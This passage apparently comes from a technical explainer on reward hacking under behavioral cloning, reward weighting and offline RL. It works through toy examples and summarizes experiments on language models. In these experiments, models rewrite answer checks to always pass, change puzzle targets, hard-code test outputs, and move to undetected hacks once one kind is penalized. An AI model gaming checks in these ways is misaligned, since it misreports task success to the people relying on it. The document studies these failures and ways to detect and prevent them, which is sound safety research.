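The designer can also fix the target at 90 instead of raising it. In the example this keeps working, because exploits score 100. It fails if the bug lets the player choose an exact score. Suppose 99 percent of the recordings are honest and one in a hundred of those scores exactly 90, while the other 1 percent use the bug to score 90 every time. Honest recordings that score 90 then make up 0.99 percent of the total and exploits make up 1 percent, so by Bayes' rule a policy given a target of 90 uses the bug about half the time.

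### When reward weighting is the same as reinforcement learning

Instead of a cutoff, a method can give trajectories more weight the higher their return. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$ in the data and $R(\tau)$ its return. Exponential weighting produces

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\eta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponentially weighted target returns in Kumar, Peng and Levine's derivation of reward-conditioned policies produce the same distribution.

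A common form of reinforcement learning has the same solution. It maximizes the expected return minus a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))]$. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for $R(\tau)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \eta\log Z - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

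The policy affects only the last term, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions match. The maximum is therefore at $\pi = \pi^*$. Supervised learning with exponentially weighted targets and RL with a KL penalty aim for the same policy, so calling the training "imitation" does not make the result any safer. What matters is $\eta$, which sets how much the method gives up in return to stay close to the data. In the game it has a large effect:

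| $\eta$ | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that exploit | 7% | 20% | 45% | 94% |
| Average true reward | 62.2 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 5.1 |

Exponential weighting also depends on the size of a score, while a filter uses only the ranking. If the bug gave 1,000 points instead of 100, a policy cloned from the top tenth would still exploit it 10 percent of the time, but a policy trained with exponential weighting at $\eta = 10$ would exploit it almost every time. A filter is therefore the more cautious choice when a flawed reward can produce extreme scores.

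### Why luck breaks these results

The equivalence holds when the policy decides the whole trajectory. In a random environment, a trajectory's probability also includes the environment's responses:

$$P(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Weighting trajectories by reward also raises the share of lucky responses, which the trained policy cannot reproduce.

Suppose a safe action always pays 3 points and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, with equal shares of the data and $\eta = 1$. RL with a KL penalty on the policy weights each action by the exponential of its average return, which is $e^3 \approx 20$ for the safe action and $e^1 \approx 2.7$ for the gamble. The policy therefore chooses the safe action 88 percent of the time and averages about 2.8 points. If each recorded trajectory is instead weighted by the exponential of its own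 return, the gamble's average weight is $0.1\,e^{10} + 0.9 \approx 2{,}204$, while the safe action's is still about 20. The policy then gambles 99 percent of the time and averages about 1 point.

Luck can also push the clone's rate of exploits above the 10 percent limit. Suppose each game starts on an easy or a hard level with equal probability. The ten exploits are all on the hard level, the 90 honest episodes that score 90 are all on the easy level, and every other episode scores 50. The totals are the same as before, so the top tenth again contains ten exploits and 90 honest episodes. But its only examples of the hard level are exploits, so the clone exploits every time it gets that level, which is half of all episodes.

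The limit still applies within each level. Only 2 percent of the hard episodes passed the filter, and 2 percent of the hard episodes were exploits, so $p/\alpha$ is 1 there. Keeping the best tenth of each level would leave ten exploits among the 50 hard episodes kept and none among the easy ones, and the overall rate would return to 10 percent. In longer games, chance can affect every step, so it is much harder to compare only episodes that faced the same situation. A quantilizer that ranks whole policies by their expected return avoids the problem, but a log of single episodes does not provide those expected returns.

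### What offline reinforcement learning can exploit

Offline RL looks for the actions with the highest estimated value. If it estimates the values in the game correctly, it exploits the bug in every episode, because 100 is more than 90. The exploit's rarity in the data kept cloning's rate at 1 percent and limited the filter's to 10 percent, but rarity alone does not stop a learner that chooses actions by their value.

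Dynamic programming can also produce exploits that no demonstrator carried out. Suppose the maze's designer adds four points for entering the Gallery and forgets to restrict the bonus to the first visit. One recorded walker turns back from the Junction to the Gallery once. Going up earns a net 3 points and coming back down loses 1, so each loop gains 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no limit on moves, endless looping from the Junction is worth about 101 points, compared with 9 for the Exit. The learned policy never leaves, although no recording contains more than one loop.

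This exploit depends on a mistake in the reward, but offline RL can also exploit mistakes in its own value estimates when the reward is correct. In the original maze, for example, the 12 points predicted for the overestimated move at the Junction existed only in the Q-function. The Q-function acts as a second proxy, and the policy can score well on it without earning even the recorded reward. Cloning and ordinary return conditioning have no learned value function to exploit.

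Pessimism gives some protection against both kinds of mistake, because rare actions get lower estimates. We can apply the penalty from the example with eleven buttons to the game, treating the three kinds of episode as three actions and multiplying the penalty by 100 to match the range of scores. These are the pessimistic estimates for logs of different sizes with the same proportions:

| Episodes in the log | Exploit | Honest, scores 90 | Honest, scores 50 |
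|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 68 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 83 | 48 |
| 100,000 | 93 | 88 | 49 |

With 1,000 episodes, the learner has only ten examples of the exploit and prefers honest play. From around 20,000 episodes on, it always exploits. The penalty measures uncertainty about the recorded reward, and a thousand examples leave little doubt that the bug gives 100 points. More data on the relevant actions corrects a mistaken value estimate, but when the reward itself is wrong, more data makes the learner more confident in the exploit. A clone would exploit 1 percent of the time however much data it had.

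Laidlaw and colleagues similarly write that offline RL suffers from a lack of coverage in the data, while reward hacking comes from a misspecified reward. They leave open whether offline RL algorithms might prevent reward hacking anyway.

Adding a cloning term to the objective does not give a quantilizer's guarantee either. Carey points out that when actions are continuous, any single action has probability zero in the demonstrations. A policy that picks the one action with the best weighted sum of reward and imitation can therefore do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. TD3+BC selects actions roughly this way. The worst case is pessimistic when similar actions have similar effects, but the cloning term alone does not ensure that they do.

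### Small changes in actions and large changes in outcomes

Many methods keep a policy safe by keeping each of its actions close to the recorded ones. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can fail to control outcomes. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The optimized policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Even with the best penalty on differences in actions, the optimized policy in this simulation was no better than the reference policy.

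Small differences in action probabilities can add up over any long episode. Suppose a demonstrator has a 0.01 percent chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, and a trained policy has a 1 percent chance. The difference is less than one percentage point per step, but over 100 steps the demonstrator makes the mistake in 1 percent of episodes and the policy in 63 percent.

Selecting actions one at a time has the same weakness. If half of the recorded actions in each state have a positive advantage label, a policy conditioned on that label takes any action at most twice as often as the demonstrators did, but a sequence of ten such actions can become up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as common. Filtering whole trajectories with $\alpha = 0.5$ would at most double the sequence's share of the training data. MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.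 Improving each decision separately let advantage conditioning do better than any recorded trajectory, but it also weakens the limit on exploits.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose limiting changes in the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is the share of time a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. They measure the change by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

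and prove that

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Both gains are relative to the reference policy. Here $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under that policy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards. The policy may visit only states and actions that the reference policy also visits. They also show that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide a guarantee of this kind.

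We can check the theorem on the original game by treating each episode as a single action. Keeping a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes makes each remaining one $1/\alpha$ times as common, so $\chi^2 = 1/\alpha - 1$. For the top tenth, $\chi^2$ is 9, and the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 14.8 points; it actually rises by 27.9. For a target of 100, $\chi^2$ is 99, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 66 points; the actual loss is 53.1.

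As behavior becomes rarer in the data, the KL divergence grows much more slowly than $\chi^2$. It is 2.3 for the top tenth and 4.6 for a target of 100, so it doubles while $\chi^2$ becomes 11 times as large. For a policy that always uses an exploit found in one episode in a million, the KL divergence is only 13.8, but $\chi^2$ is about a million. A KL penalty may therefore be too weak to stop a policy from using a very rare exploit that scores highly. The chi-squared penalty is stronger, but using the theorem to choose its strength requires an estimate of $r$, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

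## What have experiments found about reward hacking in offline and supervised training?

In the game with a scoring bug, a clone exploited the bug only as often as the exploit appeared in its recordings, while repeated selection by score made a rare exploit the usual behavior. Both results assumed policies that fit their data perfectly. Experiments with language models show how far these results hold for large networks. For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on recorded answers is behavioral cloning, and SFT on only those that pass a test is filtered cloning.

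Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. A hack in the finished model may therefore come from the recordings, how they were selected, or the later RL.

### A puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can compute both the proxy reward and the true one. The model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each given number exactly once and equals a target. For example, if the numbers are 44, 19 and 35 and the target is 98, a solution is 44 + 19 + 35. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another, and it returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned check passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. An answer is a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one.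 The model may, for instance, change the target or replace the check with one that always passes.

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained on the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. No one had told o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The filter used the proxy reward, so it kept every hack. It hardly raised the share of hacks, however, because it discarded only about 400 failures.

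The researchers then used RL to train eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, on new puzzles. The RL algorithm samples several answers to each puzzle and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It used the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, but never the true reward.

Without the supervised stage, only two of the eight models learned to hack. The other six got better at solving the puzzles. One of these six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shows most clearly what the data contributed:

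| Training before RL | Hacking after RL |
|---|---|
| No supervised stage | Did not learn to hack |
| SFT with 1.2% hacks | 96% of answers |
| SFT with all hacks removed | Close to zero |

The model trained on clean data also solved the most puzzles, about 78 percent. In the model tested, neither contaminated data nor RL alone was enough to cause hacking. Hacking was still close to zero after SFT on the contaminated data, then rose within about 100 steps of RL. As it rose, the model solved fewer puzzles honestly.

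RL can only reinforce a hack that the model tries. Training sampled eight answers per puzzle in each of five passes over up to 4,000 puzzles, for a total of up to 160,000 answers. A model that hacks 1 percent of the time would produce about 1,600 hacks in 160,000 answers, even if the rate never rose, while a one-in-a-million hack would probably never appear. A few bad examples in the supervised data can therefore have a much larger effect after RL than before it.

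### How faithfully did the models copy the hacks?

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, repeated the supervised stage with Qwen3-8B and the same data. After this stage and before any RL, the model hacked in 4.7 percent of its answers, about four times the share in the recordings. This is possibly because o4-mini hacked when it was stuck, and a smaller model gets stuck more often. For example, if the teacher is stuck on 4 percent of puzzles and hacks 30 percent of those, it hacks 1.2 percent of all puzzles. A student that copies this habit but is stuck on 16 percent of puzzles will hack 4.8 percent. Without a measurement from before the supervised stage, it is uncertain how much of the 4.7 percent came from the data.

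Models trained on the same contaminated data also responded differently to RL. Qwen3-8B reached a hacking rate of 80 to 90 percent during training, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they did not test that explanation.

One experiment varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 training examples, using three 3-billion-parameter models. With 5 percent hacks, Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 19 percent of its answers after RL, and a version specialized for code did so in about 40 percent. With 10 or 20 percent hacks, both reached about 45 to 52 percent. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached about 80 percent at all three shares, but more slowly with 5 percent hacks.

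Supervised data may also have reduced hacking. Qwen2.5-3B was one of two models that learned to hack from RL alone, and it hacked about 60 percent of the time. With a supervised stage in which 95 percent of the examples were honest, it hacked only 19 percent of the time. The honest examples may have made it better at earning the reward legitimately. Training on 2,000 honest examples and no hacks would have tested this, but the smallest share of hacks in the comparison was 5 percent.

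The hacks also differed between the two training routes. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen hacks in its supervised data, almost always replaced the check. Qwen2.5-3B, trained by RL alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. This suggests that Qwen2.5-7B learned its hack from the supervised data, although the two models also differ in size.

### Hacking on other tasks

To test whether the reward hacking would carry over to ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the models problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Each model could see up to three tests, and the researchers hid the rest. Another language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests did so by copying the tests' expected answers or returning a fixed value.

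The share of hacks among Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions rose from 3 percent before any training to 38 percent after SFT and RL. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3 percent after SFT and rose to 17 percent after RL. The hacks also differed in kind, because the puzzle data had taught models to replace the check rather than copy expected answers. On harder problems from LeetCode, the rates after RL were between 10 and 14 percent.

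These rates can overstate the change. They count hacks as a share of passing solutions, so a model that becomes worse at honest programming will have a higher rate even if it hacks no more often. The judge's labels also agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers' labels. Still, most of the rise for Qwen3-8B came during RL, so the supervised data alone did not produce it.

### When a penalty leads to a different hack

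RL can also shift a model from one hack to another. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted part of the reward whenever they detected a hack, which held hacking below 20 percent while the model kept improving at the puzzles. Their detector caught every kind of hack because hacking in this task always requires a file change that a program can detect.

Ward and colleagues tested a detector that caught every case in which the model replaced a check with one that always passes, but no other hacks. Under the penalty for detected hacks, Qwen3-8B stopped replacing checks this way and instead deleted the rule that each number must appear exactly once. The share of its answers that did this rose from 1.6 percent before RL to about 26 percent by the end, when a developer relying on the detector would have seen no hacks.

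### Training on a model's own correct answers

The hacks in Countdown-Code came from another model. In rejection fine-tuning, a model instead generates its own training data. It answers many problems, and supervised training continues on the answers that a grader marks correct. This is one round of filtered behavioral cloning on the model's own outputs.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested it with a model that had already begun to hack. They hid the correct answer to each math problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number, and set up a similar leak for programming tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by RL on these prompts and stopped early, before hacking took over. The model then answered the training problems again, and the researchers kept the correct answers and selected a subset for supervised training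 in one of three ways:

- Random selection ignored whether an answer relied on the leak.
- TRACE, an existing detector, cuts the written reasoning short at several points and makes the model answer immediately. If a small part of the reasoning is enough for the right answer, the model may have used a shortcut.
- GRIFT, their own method, computes how training on an answer would change the model's weights, and compresses this gradient into a short vector. A clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups. A reviewer looks at 16 examples from each group to decide which contains the hacks. In the experiments, a strong language model played the reviewer.

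To measure true accuracy, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training | Math, true | Math, with leak | Code, true | Code, with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped RL (starting point) | 30.5 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 49.5 |
| More RL with the leak | 5.7 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 81.9 |
| SFT, random selection | 32.0 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 54.6 |
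| SFT, filtered by TRACE | 35.0 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 67.2 |
| SFT, filtered by GRIFT | 37.1 | 45.7 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| RL without any leak | 48.4 | – | 36.5 | – |

RL on the leaky prompts introduced the hacking before the supervised stage began. On math, further RL on those prompts nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve problems without the leak, while one round of SFT on randomly selected correct answers did little harm. This is consistent with the limit on how much a single selection can amplify an exploit. But the comparison didn't control for the amount of training, so it can't show that supervised training is safer at equal performance.

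Supervised training did less well on code. Random selection lowered true accuracy to 15.9 percent, about the same as continued RL. TRACE's filter did no better, and it left the model relying more on the leak than random selection did. Only GRIFT's filter improved on the starting point.

Even GRIFT's filter was imperfect. On math, 88 percent of the answers it kept passed the test with a wrong leaked answer, compared with 71 percent for TRACE. The remaining gap to clean training could come from the imperfect filter or from the extra RL the clean model received. Supervised training on answers filtered with the true labels would separate these causes, but the published comparison does not include it.

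Wang and colleagues also studied multiple-choice logic questions with no leak, where a model can be right by guessing. If a model works out 30 percent of the answers and guesses among five options on the rest, it gets about 44 percent right, and almost a third of its correct answers are lucky guesses with bad reasoning. Filtering by the final answer keeps all of these guesses, just as return conditioning keeps gambles that happened to win. Random selection reached 48.3 percent on the test, and GRIFT's filter reached 53.5 percent. With about 230 test questions, each result has a standard error of about 3 points, so the benefit of the filter is uncertain.

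### When half of the recordings are hacks

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, without RL, on recordings of advanced models solving multi-step programming tasks. In half of the recordings, the model had obtained a passing score by subverting the task. The researchers then simulated a reviewer who recognizes only 20 percent of the hacks but never flags an honest solution.

Discarding the flagged recordings leaves most of the hacks in the data. Out of every 100 recordings, 50 are hacks and the reviewer removes ten of them, which leaves 40 hacks among 90 recordings, or 44 percent. To bring the share down to 5 percent, the reviewer would have to find about 95 percent of the hacks. To bring it down to 1.2 percent, which was enough to cause trouble in Countdown-Code, the reviewer would have to find nearly 99 percent of them.

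On 99 new tasks, the models trained on all the recordings or on the imperfectly filtered ones hacked more often than models trained by any other method. The others, including a model trained on perfectly filtered data, hacked in less than about 5 percent of tasks. Because the experiment included no RL, the extra hacking must have come from the supervised data. The models in the recordings had been told to hack, but the researchers deleted that instruction from the training data, so the new models learned to hack without being asked.

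When the prompt told it to subvert the task, the model trained on perfectly filtered data did so in about 30 percent of tasks, roughly as often as the original Qwen3-32B. Filtering had kept the model from learning new hacks but had not made it less likely to hack when told to.

Ward and colleagues' own method, GRAFT, uses the flagged recordings instead of discarding them. It adds two small groups of neurons to each layer of the network. Flagged hacks train only the first group, while nearly all other recordings train both. Deleting the first group after training should remove much of what the model learned about hacking, including what it learned from hacks the reviewer missed.

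The resulting model never hacked, even when told to, and solved as many tasks as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without the instruction to hack, GRAFT's advantage was less clear. A version that trained both groups on everything and then deleted one also rarely hacked, and it solved more tasks. Each method had only one training run, so small differences may be noise.

### Honest answers that increased hacking

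Removing every hack from the training data may not prevent reward hacking. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so an honest solution would fail that test and a hack would add a special case to pass it. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and 28 percent of its solutions were hacks.

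The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, kept honest ones, and checked them by hand and with a language model. This produced 146 examples, each with written reasoning followed by a correct program. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on two versions of the examples, one that kept the instruction to pass the tests in the prompt and one that removed it.

On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the instruction hacked less than it had before training. The model trained without the instruction hacked significantly more, although both models learned from the same answers, none of which contained a hack. Neither RL nor a failure to filter out hacks can therefore explain this result.

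The reasoning before the answers probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that a test was wrong in 20 percent. In one example, the function had to return the smallest of three numbers. The model noticed that the expected result for 10, 20 and 0 was 20 and considered adding a special case to satisfy the test, but then wrote the correct function. When the prompt contains the instruction, such thoughts are a response to it, but training without the instruction teaches the model to have them unprompted.

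Training on honest answers can raise the hacking rate if it makes a model consider hacking more often. Suppose a model considers using a special case in 5 percent of its answers and does so in half of those, so it hacks in 2.5 percent of all answers. After training on honest examples, it might consider special cases in 30 percent of answers but use them in only a quarter of those. It would then hack in 7.5 percent of all answers.

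This calculation also suggests that the result should depend on how often the model hacked before training, which is consistent with the experiments. After training on the same 146 examples without the instruction, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more when the instruction was deleted than when it was kept.

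Azarbal and colleagues also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs contain no visible sign of it. This seems to work best when both models share the same origin. The effect also appeared in other OpenAI models, which suggests that subliminal learning is not the whole explanation, but it may have contributed to the larger effect on GPT-4o-mini. The study did not train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would be a more direct test. Its dataset was also small and covered one kind of task.

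Khalifa and colleagues obtained the reverse effect with inoculation prompting. During RL, they told the model about the loophole, and it hacked in nearly every answer. After they removed this instruction, it hardly hacked at all. Training on the same action can therefore produce different habits depending on the prompt. Azarbal later applied this by modifying RL to generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and then train on them under a more permissive one.

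These results mean that the case for imitation depends on the clone learning both what the demonstrator did and under what circumstances. A clone that doesn't see the demonstrator's instructions can learn to do unprompted what the demonstrator did only when asked.

### Can pessimism protect against a wrong reward?

None of these experiments trained a Q-function on a fixed log, and none compared cloning, return conditioning and offline RL on the same flawed reward at equal performance. Without equal performance, a method may hack less only because it is worse at earning reward of any kind. Adding the missing methods to Countdown-Code would still leave the test incomplete, because its pass-or-fail reward makes return conditioning nearly the same as filtered cloning. The task would need a score with several levels to distinguish them.

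In theory, however, offline RL can sometimes tolerate a wrong reward. A pessimistic learner avoids actions that its data doesn't cover well, so if the data contains only good behavior, the learner should avoid bad behavior whatever the reward.

Suppose a robot walks along a ledge, and every recording shows it walking safely. By mistake, the designer subtracts half a point for each step instead of adding it. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forever is worth $-0.5/(1-0.99) = -50$. Stepping off the ledge would end the episode and stop the losses, but no recording shows it. Three assumptions about that step lead to different behavior:

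| What the learner assumes or sees | Value of walking | Value of stepping off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pessimism, and the network guesses 0 for stepping off | −50 | 0 | Step off |
| Full pessimism: a loss of one point per step forever | −50 | −100 | Walk |
| Many recorded falls, each costing half a point | −50 | −0.5 | Step off |

In the second row, pessimism produces the right behavior even though the reward has the wrong sign. The learner chooses a known loss over an unknown action because it has to assign that action a lower value. A reward of zero everywhere would also keep the robot walking, because walking would have a value of 0 and stepping off would still have a value of −100.

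The third row shows that this protection fails when the data contains enough recordings of the bad action to make the learner confident in the wrong reward, as with the scoring bug. In the robot experiments, noisy recordings of failures helped offline RL because the reward correctly marked them as failures. When the reward is wrong, such recordings fill the gap in coverage that had kept the learner safe.

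Narrow coverage doesn't guarantee good behavior either, because pessimism helps only when the recorded behavior is good. With a reward of zero everywhere, a pessimistic learner in the original maze would prefer the moves recorded most often and could walk to the Dead end, as four of the six recorded walkers did.

Some methods for training language models on human preferences use this idea more selectively. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) introduces POWER-DL, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point only where the preference data give little coverage and lets it follow the data elsewhere. A standard divergence penalty ignores coverage, so it can also restrict the model where evidence is plentiful. POWER-DL addresses hacking that arises because a few unreliable comparisons make a poor answer look good. But if people consistently prefer a flawed kind of answer, the data will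 cover that preference well, and the method will learn it.
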